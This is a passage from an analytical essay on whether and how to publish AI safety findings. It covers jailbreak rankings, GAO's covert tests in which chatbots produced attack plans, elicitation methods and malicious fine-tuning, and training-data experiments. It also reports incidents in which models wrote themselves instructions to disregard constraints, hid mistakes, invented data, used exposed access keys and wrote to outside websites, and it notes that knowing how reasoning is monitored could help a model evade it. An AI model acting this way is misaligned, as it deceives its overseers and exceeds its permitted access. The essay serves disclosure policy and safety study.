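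FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models in several areas of misuse and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a technique as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for either of the other two models cost less than $300, and for the weaker of the two, an attack that worked in every area tested cost only $58.

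Some of the successful techniques combined ideas that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes, which limits what attackers gained from the ranking. Every weakness belonged to a known class that other developers already defended against. This made the result embarrassing for the weaker developers, who could have fixed the problem without a research breakthrough. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

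There is still little evidence that rankings make developers improve. FAR.AI's ranking dates from July 2026 and Gray Swan's tracker from December. A later improvement might also have another cause, since developers often change their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A ranking therefore needs a date, and attackers who rely on an old one may find that the weakness is gone.

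Private reporting can produce faster results when the developer cooperates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model with one layer of protection switched off. On a test about evading biological screening, the remaining layer rarely refused, though versions with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the corrected version refused every request. The public learned of the problem in December, after the fix.

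The same sequence would suit rankings. Testers could tell each developer its result, allow a fixed time for repairs and then publish every model's score, including those of models that remained weak. The deadline matters most for developers that ignore private reports, because publication lets customers and regulators put pressure on them. This process won't help much with models that people can download.

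### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, named the companies whose chatbots it tested but withheld which chatbot produced which result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the chatbots provided information for building a bomb to cause mass casualties. The other two provided information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. In each case, this took less than 12 hours.

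*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario, and its investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four, so they improvised. They planned to stop once a chatbot had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without success. They then consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited suggested locations. They did not build a device and could not verify every step.

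GAO found that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots had assembled it into viable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. The chatbots posed an attention hazard because they selected targets and methods from a mass of public facts. A defender's published shortlist might also help an attacker do this. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that only three fell short of its current policies. A company that checks answers one at a time can therefore miss a dangerous plan made largely of answers that look acceptable.

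The published report omits the prompts and the instructions for the attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh of GAO said this was for safety reasons. GAO also withheld the techniques it used to get past the safeguards, saying only that these techniques were common. These omissions are easy to justify because the missing material would be a data hazard.

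GAO's reason for calling the chatbots A, B, C and D is less clear. All four failed, so naming them would not direct attackers to a single weak product, though it would give them modest guidance by showing which chatbot had helped with which kind of attack. A better reason is that readers might have mistaken the results for a ranking, although GAO tested each chatbot only once and gave them different tasks. The letters also spare each company some embarrassment and make it harder for customers to pressure any one of them. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, but outsiders could check this only by repeating the tests.

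Publicity about the tests is itself an attention hazard. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, warned that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook", FedScoop reports. Al-Zawahiri took a similar message from al-Qaeda's enemies, that a terrible weapon was easy to get. Hassan was trying to persuade Congress to act, and a vague warning might not have persuaded it. Officials can reduce the hazard by giving equal prominence to the obstacles, such as the refusals and account suspensions that GAO's investigators encountered.

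### Suppression that backfires

Bostrom's *Spycatcher* example shows that trying to ban a book can win it readers. Suppression can also confirm that information is correct. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The lawsuit revealed that his account, unlike many other guesses, contained something worth hiding. After a newspaper printed an amateur researcher's letter on the same subject, the government dropped its case and the magazine published the article.

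A developer can give a similar clue by deleting a passage after publication, because readers can compare the two versions. A tester can give one by leaving a model out of a table that normally includes them all. If Gray Swan removed only its weakest models, attackers would know to look for the missing names.

Suppose a developer has 100 findings, five of them dangerous, and withholds those five and one harmless one. A reader who notices an omission can infer a five in six chance that the missing finding is dangerous. If the developer withholds 20 harmless findings along with the five, the chance falls to one in five. A developer that publishes almost everything therefore draws more attention to each omission.

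Developers can avoid much of this problem by deciding what to withhold before they know the results and applying the same rule to every model. GAO's letters work this way because they cover all four chatbots. A rule against naming the pathogen in any test item reveals nothing about any particular pathogen. But a rule that covers many harmless findings also lets a company hide its mistakes. An outside reviewer with access to everything the rule covers could report how many of the withheld findings are dangerous and whether the company left out any serious failures, without revealing what was removed from each place.

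## Template hazards: elicitation methods that others can copy

Template hazards arise when others copy a process, a structure or a role model. They can arise without anyone passing on secret data or a new idea. Bostrom called processes and structures implicit forms of information, and a firm may never have written down the ones it uses.

Elicitation can create template hazards. For example, a group planning an attack could pair biologists with people skilled in using language models, as Anthropic did, without seeing any of Anthropic's prompts.

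Only some of what testers learn about elicitation is a template. A way of arranging tools, prompts and repeated attempts is a template because a reader has to rebuild it but can then apply it to other models and tasks. A file of exact prompts is instead a data hazard, since someone can use it without understanding why it works.

| What a report discloses about elicitation | Mode of transfer | What a reader can do with it |
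|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts, training data or a modified copy of the model | Data | Use it directly |
| How the tools, prompts and repeated attempts fit together | Template | Build something similar around another model |
| That better elicitation raised the score | Idea | Decide that it is worth trying |
| Hours, staff and budget | Usually none | Judge how hard the testers tried |

A template can stay useful longer than data such as an exact prompt. The prompt may stop working when the developer updates the model, but a good template may work even better with the next one.

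Elicitation can make a large difference, as the GPT-4 Turbo hacking test showed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which several techniques each improved a model's benchmark results enough to rival much larger models. Testers also have no natural stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching a motivated attacker's effort, but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

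Repeated attempts show why a template can be valuable in one field and nearly useless in another. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but the user also has to recognise the success. Someone attacking software can run each program to see which one works, while someone with 20 plans for a laboratory procedure may have to do the experiments to find the good one.

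Voting, or taking the model's most common answer, is a possible substitute, but it helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that more votes did not improve a model's score on biology questions. A description of how to organise repeated attempts therefore probably helps more with cyberattacks than with making biological weapons.

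### Auto-GPT and the ARC Evals redactions

The best-documented case of someone copying a safety test dates from 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could work as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it take actions, see the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent, later told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him.

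A short account of a safety test can lead an outsider to build something similar, as Richards did with Auto-GPT without needing the testers' code or transcripts. Auto-GPT was not a weapon, and Richards was not trying to hurt anyone.

That summer ARC Evals published a fuller report on how well agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. The group left out complete transcripts of the agents' work and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. It offered to consider requests from safety researchers for more access, and planned to share some of the material with AI laboratories and policymakers. It said it might publish the material later if the risk became clearly minimal or further analysis justified it.

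ARC Evals did not believe these redactions made the world safer. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. It also thought most of the relevant people would have approved. But some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, and the question had received little public discussion, so ARC Evals chose to "err on the side of caution for the time being".

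It had some evidence that withholding would achieve little. It argued that a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models, had developed independently before ARC Evals published its work. This is evidence of what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, but it is not conclusive, because LangChain was a set of parts for programmers and Auto-GPT was a finished program that made the idea famous. The system card may have brought Auto-GPT forward by an unknown number of weeks or months.

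The redactions also did not cover general descriptions like the one that had inspired Richards, and ARC Evals continued to publish them. Withholding transcripts can stop people from copying particular techniques or learning exactly where an agent fails, but not from imitating an arrangement that takes a paragraph to explain. To prevent that, a developer would have to withhold the paragraph as well, and readers would then not know what the test involved.

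### Christiano's argument for sharing

To explain its view, ARC Evals referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the project. Christiano argued for publishing test tasks, results and frank discussions of what agents do well and badly. He would also publish details of how testers built the agents if the results were hard to understand without them, even if those details slightly improved on existing methods.

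His main reason was that people handle risks better when they know what AI can do. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and may rely on precautions that the models can defeat. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so written reports mostly inform everyone else. The engineers most eager to speed up AI would therefore learn the least. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster AI progress.

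Christiano also thought faster progress on agents might do little harm. An agent that works in steps, using language people can read, is easier to supervise than a single system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents. If that continued, a small investment in agents later could produce a sudden jump in ability. Making some of the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later, when a surprise would be more dangerous.

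This part of his argument can be written as a simple sum. Suppose a publication brings AI progress forward by one day:

**Net gain, in present days = g × v − 1**

Here g is the number of days that society gets back later because some improvements have already happened, and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now. Christiano guessed that g was 0.5, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. He thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, and often much more. If g is 0.5 and v is 2, the gain is zero. If g is still 0.5 but v is 4, society gains the equivalent of one day. If g is zero, society loses a day whatever v is. Christiano was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents was good or bad, and he did not recommend doing it on purpose.

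His essay was mainly about the risk that AI systems take control from people, so it does not settle what to do about misuse. Having more time later does not make a would-be poisoner less dangerous. The point about who learns from reports may even count against publication here, because a novice attacker is one of the outsiders who lack a feel for what models can do, and might learn more from a good written account than an expert would.

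The details that ARC Evals withheld in 2023 are unlikely to matter much now, because agents are ordinary products and the UK's AI Security Institute gives away evaluation software with a ready-made agent. Today's harder cases involve methods that bring out a model's ability at a specific dangerous task.

### Should public reports describe elicitation?

Readers of a safety report need to know something about how the developer elicited the model's abilities to judge what a low score means. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts for their reporting standard, therefore want developers to describe how they prompted the model, which tools it had, how many attempts it made and how much computing power it could use. If the full details are too sensitive to release, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's attestation.

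Developers have disclosed less. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed available that spring, but none fully described the elicitation for any of its chemical or biological benchmarks.

In discussions at the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to publish the details of their elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum advised sharing the details only within trusted networks, though it accepted that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation and general principles, such as the use of tools.

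Governments face the same question when they share information with each other. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed rules for what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts elsewhere. She would have them share evaluation standards and general testing software by default. She puts detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation, in a "Gray Area" to be decided case by case. Sharing these methods could help more institutes run good tests, but a leak could help someone bring out the abilities the tests were meant to reveal.

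Other groups have tried to draw the line more precisely. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, distinguish testing for dangerous capabilities from eliciting more dangerous ones. Countries and companies have a shared interest in warning each other about a dangerous system, but methods for making a system more dangerous may be too sensitive to share. The distinction is hard to apply, because a thorough test has to bring out as much ability as possible. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian member of a network of government AI institutes recommends openness by default, except for material such as a step-by-step "playbook" for defeating a model's safeguards. (ISED is Canada's innovation department.)

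Before publishing an elicitation method, a developer could reasonably ask whether it is already common and whether it helps mainly with harmful tasks. Giving a model web search and letting it check its work is common and helps with almost everything, so disclosing it gives attackers very little. Publishing a new way of dividing up a weapons-related task so that a model handles the hardest part could help attackers. The developer could instead report that it used specialist help and extra attempts, say how much the score rose, and keep the procedure private.

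Some secrecy about elicitation protects only the company. Better ways of combining tools and attempts also improve products, so a rival would want them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators who work for several AI companies might unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Such a leak closely resembles Bostrom's original example of a competitor copying a firm's processes. It could cost the first company money, but it would not help a terrorist cause harm.

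Charnock and colleagues do not think this risk justifies withholding information from evaluators. Evaluators who know how the company ran its own tests can find blind spots and are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors may read documents but not take them away. These measures work better for files than for know-how, because evaluators still know a method after their access ends.

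Figures on elicitation effort are the easiest to classify. Suppose a developer reports a reassuringly low score and adds that one employee spent three hours on elicitation. The three-hour figure gives attackers no technique to copy, but it would embarrass the developer because readers would realise that the low score meant little. A developer that withholds such a figure cannot plausibly claim to be protecting the public from attackers.

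### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced a more difficult decision in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Testing the models only as released would have underestimated the danger, because a determined attacker could train them further. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used the company's own training methods to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

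The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and enough money for computing that might cost millions of dollars. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then gave it additional training in each field.

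The modified model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, a rival downloadable model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in downloadable models. They had not given the rivals the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

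OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model did not reach the High threshold. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original models.

Wallace and colleagues published the scores and a summary of their method, but not the modified models. They acknowledged that even a summary might inform attackers, but thought the benefits of transparency were greater because they had shared "only high-level details".

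Publishing a summary but withholding the modified model was sensible. People with the money and skills to run such a project would already know that further training can change a model's behaviour, and people without those skills could do little with a summary. Releasing the model would have been much more hazardous, because it would have given both groups the finished result and nobody could have recalled it. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" describes people who are capable enough to use a finding but would not have thought of it themselves. The summary helps few people in that zone, while the model would have helped many.

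Without the full procedure, outsiders cannot fully check whether OpenAI tried hard enough. It helps that SecureBio, an outside organisation, took part in the testing, but it tested a model that OpenAI had already modified, so its results could not show what a better method of modification would have achieved. An independent reviewer with access to the full procedure could have judged whether OpenAI's effort was sufficient without publishing the procedure.

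The conclusion also covers only the elicitation methods known at the time. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can apply methods invented later. A new template published for a harmless purpose may therefore make an old model more dangerous, even though its files have not changed.

### AI models as an audience

Published findings also reach AI models through their training data. Published test questions spoil later tests this way, and ISED's guidance describes two partial remedies. Evaluators can put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in each file so that developers can find the file and remove it from the training data. They can also keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. If a model gets 90% of the public questions right but only 70% of equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned from the public set.

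A developer can use a test's published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. ISED's guidance therefore suggests that evaluators may need to withhold a large share of the questions, rather than just a few, to keep the test useful.

Models might also imitate the behaviour they find in their training text. Bostrom calls the human version a role model hazard. He mentions the "Werther" effect, named after a wave of suicides that followed the publication of a novel by Goethe in 1774, and cites studies linking news reports of prominent suicides to later ones. AI developers publish many accounts of models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down. If a model learns from these accounts how an AI assistant is supposed to behave, publishing them might help cause the same misbehaviour.

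Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes them small by current standards. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers changed only the text about AI:

- One model learned from ordinary web text.
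- For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. Their filter flagged about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training.
- A third learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems misbehave, which made up about 1% of its training data.
- A fourth learned from ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

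The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios included 2,671 based on articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations closely related to these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread to new situations.

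| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Extra text about misbehaving AI made the model worse by only six percentage points, and only in scenarios that resembled the added documents. It made no difference in the textbook scenarios. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

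The pattern changed after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The model that had seen extra misbehaviour now made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had seen ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bostrom similarly remarks that people can become wiser by "knowing something about the dark side". But when the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm survived post-training.

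These experiments are weak evidence that safety reports make AI models dangerous. Someone choosing at random between two actions would pick the misaligned one half the time, so a score of 45% or 51% does not show a strong preference for misbehaviour. The models were too simple to carry out a long deception, and choosing an answer is different from acting on it. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers could not repeat it to see how much the results varied by chance. They also did not use some of the post-training methods that leading developers use.

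The quantity of text was also unrealistic. The model with bad examples was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, with an average of 2,780 documents for every article scenario. If a 200-page system card contains 125,000 tokens, that equals about 44,000 system cards. Adding text late in training took about a tenth as much, which is still thousands of cards. The experiment that removed text is closer to real conditions, but it took out fiction, news and general discussion of AI as well as safety research, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing any one of them.

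Even if the effect turns out to be larger in bigger models, withholding safety findings would be a poor remedy, because a developer can add examples of good behaviour to its own training data without depriving the public of information. In the experiments, this worked almost as well when the researchers did it in the last 1% of the initial training, and it lowered average scores on general ability tests by only two to four percentage points.

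Tice and colleagues see a case for removing some kinds of text from training data. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. This danger is more specific than imitation, because the model would gain information it could use. Authors can put canary strings in such documents and still publish them for human readers, but this protects only models whose developers check for them.

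## Signaling hazards: what findings and silences reveal about the firm

When a developer admits that it took days to notice its models breaking into another company's computers, readers learn that the developer was not watching closely, but almost nothing about how to break into computers. A signal carries information about its sender, whatever its subject, and Bostrom observes that embarrassing facts often cause harm this way. Silence can also be a signal if readers expected the developer to speak.

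### Harms that fall on the firm

A finding that makes a developer look careless can drive away customers, investors and staff. The developer can protect its reputation by fixing problems or by not looking for them. Bostrom describes psychological research on people who put off studying until the night before an exam so that they can blame a bad mark on lack of preparation. Similarly, a developer that barely tests its safeguards has few bad results to explain.

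Findings can also help competitors. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and later outlined how it had rebuilt the safeguards. It began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single ones, and it turned the failures into new tests. A rival could copy both ideas. OpenAI might lose a small lead, but everyone else could benefit because the rival's models would be safer.

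The third harm is legal. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from AI companies. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Another source is a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator two days before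 the complaint, ahead of a planned sale of shares. According to the complaint, that document warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The groups cite these statements as evidence that the companies know about the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it. Nobody could use the statements to build a weapon, but they are a hazard to the companies because a court might treat them as proof that the companies knew, much as Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard makes people targets for what they know. If the suit is justified, though, the companies deserve the harm, and the statements are a hazard only from their point of view.

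Lawsuits like this give executives a reason to say less and testers a reason to write less down. But silence would have only partly protected the companies, because the groups also cite press reports of AI agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company that sells shares to the public also has to disclose its main risks to investors, in a document that opposing lawyers can read.

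### Removing the name, the method and the conclusion

A company can call an embarrassing finding dangerous when it would harm only the company. One way to check is to remove details from the finding in stages and ask after each stage which harm remains.

1. Remove the firm's name and anything else that identifies it. Damage to its reputation and most of its legal exposure disappear. Help to attackers and competitors usually remains.
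2. Remove the method, meaning any detail of how someone did the thing. Recipes, exploits and techniques that others could copy disappear.
3. Remove the conclusion that the thing happened or is possible. Idea hazards disappear, and only the topic is left.

A developer can test whether a finding is a security hazard by imagining it published without the firm's name, then also without the method. If removing the name would eliminate the harm, the developer has no security reason to withhold the finding. If removing the method would eliminate it, the developer can publish the finding and keep the method private. There is a security case for complete silence only if the conclusion alone would still give attackers serious help. The name is removed only as a thought experiment, so the published version can still carry it.

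| Finding | Harm left without the name | Harm left without the method as well |
|---|---|---|
| A reassuring score came from a badly designed test | Almost none | Almost none |
| The company broke its own training rule, then corrected the mistake | Almost none | Almost none |
| A model found and used someone's exposed access key | Misuse, if the account shows where the key was and it still works | Very little, since attackers already look for exposed keys |
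| One technique defeats several companies' safeguards | Misuse | The idea that such a technique exists |
| A chatbot can be cheaper to train | Help to competitors | The idea that cheaper training is possible |

None of these harms would outlast the removal of the conclusion.

The method can help attackers, competitors or both, so the developer still has to ask who would want it. Removing the name can also mislead. The groups behind the California suit say that OpenAI did not discover its July intrusion into Hugging Face until days after it happened. If a developer were still that slow to notice intrusions, attackers could learn from its name where they could work undisturbed, just as they can learn from a ranking of weak safeguards which model to choose. The name would then provide some misuse uplift, but only until the developer fixed the weakness.

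Weak testing is usually a clearer case. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) describe cybersecurity tests in which Meta said it had used models "without guardrails". The models still refused requests, so the tests may have understated what the models could do. Even without Meta's name, this would be a useful warning to anyone who designs such tests. An attacker might infer that the models were more capable than their scores suggested, but would not learn how to use them.

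Once a company has corrected a missed commitment, its account of the failure can help other developers. Ninzaverse, a newsletter, describes a paper in which OpenAI researchers admitted that the company had broken one of its own safety rules for months, affecting at least seven released GPT-5 models. The company noticed after someone built a program that detects when a researcher accidentally breaks the rule while training a reasoning model. The program alerts the researcher privately, then posts the case where all staff can see it. Even with OpenAI's name removed, the paper would show other developers that they might be making the same mistake and how to catch it. Three AI safety organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, reviewed a draft of the paper before publication.

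Disclosing a lapse while it is still going on can help attackers. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months. If Anthropic had announced this at the time, a contractor could have exploited the gap. Once the filters were back on, the admission could embarrass Anthropic but no longer help anyone get around them.

### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

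OpenAI decided to publish a series of incidents after keeping quiet about an earlier one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode.

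OpenAI said the field lacked standards for reporting such incidents, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define them. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI had no routine for these cases, but it did not prevent the company from publishing. The silence also added to the damage, because readers learned both that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved and that the public might not have found out without outside researchers.

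A company that considers only its own losses will publish an incident if:

**L < q × F**

A company that considers only its own losses will disclose an incident if L is less than q × F, where L is what it loses by admitting the incident, q is the chance that outsiders will discover it anyway, and F is what it loses if they do. To use invented numbers, if L is $10 million, F is $40 million and q is 20%, the expected loss from silence is $8 million, so silence is cheaper. If q rises to 50%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the company does better to publish. Researchers who look for traces of misbehaving agents raise q, which gives companies a reason to disclose even incidents the researchers would never have found. But the calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, so a company that follows it may hide an incident that other people urgently need to know about.

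On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. One model added unauthorised instructions to its own working summaries, including some to disregard its constraints. Another wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In other cases, models used an exposed access key, put files on the public internet to cite as sources, and passed messages between training runs.

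Even with OpenAI's name removed, other developers can learn from the general accounts what to look for, and governments can learn what can go wrong. The accounts give a human attacker very little help. The exposed key was a data hazard for its owner as long as it worked, and the exact text of a model's instructions to itself might give someone ideas for a jailbreak. Both are details of method, so OpenAI could disclose the incidents without them.

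OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". Its new process only partly meets this aim. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. The six published reports do not show how many incidents OpenAI considered and left out, a number it could publish without helping an attacker.

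Counts of published incidents can be misleading, because a company that searches hard and reports honestly may look worse than one that does neither. A company with no published incidents might have safer models, or it might have read fewer transcripts. The comparison would be fairer if each company published how many transcripts it reviewed and how it chose them.

### Scores with safeguards on or off

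A test with safeguards on shows how a model behaves for ordinary users, while a test with safeguards off shows what someone could get from the model after bypassing them. Bowen and colleagues want developers to run and report both tests. They reviewed what companies had published about models from 2024 and found that most reports left out at least one of the two.

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
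|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | No results |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No results | Results, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | One general sentence that does not identify the version | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No results | A brief check on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
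| DeepSeek, V3 | No results | No results |

The omission was particularly important for Gemini 1.5 because Google let customers train the model further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Readers of a report on the protected version therefore learned little about what those customers could do.

Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why one result is not enough. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which models almost never refuse. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. A report on ability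 alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on ability, at 55% and 45%.

The experiment illustrates the argument but measures the models only roughly, because 10–15% of 39 requests is four to six answers. It also suggests that the missing scores would have helped attackers little, because they could have made the same estimate from the public questions. A high score might still have alarmed customers and regulators.

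The score with safeguards on carries a little more risk, for the same reason as a ranking of weak models. High ability combined with weak safeguards is the result that is most clearly both hazardous and embarrassing. The developer then has good reason to repair the safeguards before publishing the figures. If it can't, as with a model people have already downloaded, delaying publication mostly protects the company.

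Knowing which version of a model a developer tested doesn't help attackers, so a developer that leaves this out has either been careless or is protecting itself.

Bowen and colleagues accept that security may sometimes prevent full publication. They want companies at least to report whether a model crossed each threshold. They also want companies to give the complete methods and results to government AI safety institutes, which would then write public summaries. This would keep sensitive details private while giving someone outside the company a chance to notice a weak test, which they could not do from a threshold result alone.

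They also consider the objection that the testing itself creates a security risk, because a company that doesn't already have an unrestricted version of its model must create one, and someone might steal it. They think strict access controls can manage this risk. In any case, the objection is about theft of the model file, so it doesn't justify hiding the score of an unrestricted version that the company has already built and tested.

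### What readers infer from silence

Readers guess at why a firm has left something out. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, discusses a paper in which OpenAI warned against certain ways of training a model's written reasoning. The paper included no examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model, and the post suggests that the company may have left them out because they were embarrassing. Examples appeared months later in an unrelated paper by Apollo Research. The guess may be wrong, since researchers leave material out for many reasons, but OpenAI still lost some trust over the omission.

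Silence can also reveal a test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of models cross a danger threshold. Developers withhold the details for 90% of the models that cross it and for 30% of the rest. Out of 100 models, 20 cross, and developers withhold the details for 18 of those. They also withhold the details for 24 of the 80 that don't cross. The chance that a model crossed, given that its details are missing, is therefore:

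**18 / (18 + 24) ≈ 43%**

Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that a model crossed a broad threshold. If the reader notices that the developer omitted the details, that chance rises to 43%. If the developer publishes them, it falls to 2 in 58, or about 3%. In both cases the developer has revealed a good deal without announcing a result. An attacker gains little from learning that the chance is 43%, but a customer or regulator might act on it.

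The same arithmetic applies to embarrassing findings. If 20% of tests contain a serious mistake, and companies withhold details at the same two rates, a test with a missing appendix has a 43% chance of containing one. A reader who knows only that a section is missing "for security reasons" cannot tell whether the omission points to a dangerous model or to a mistake by the company.

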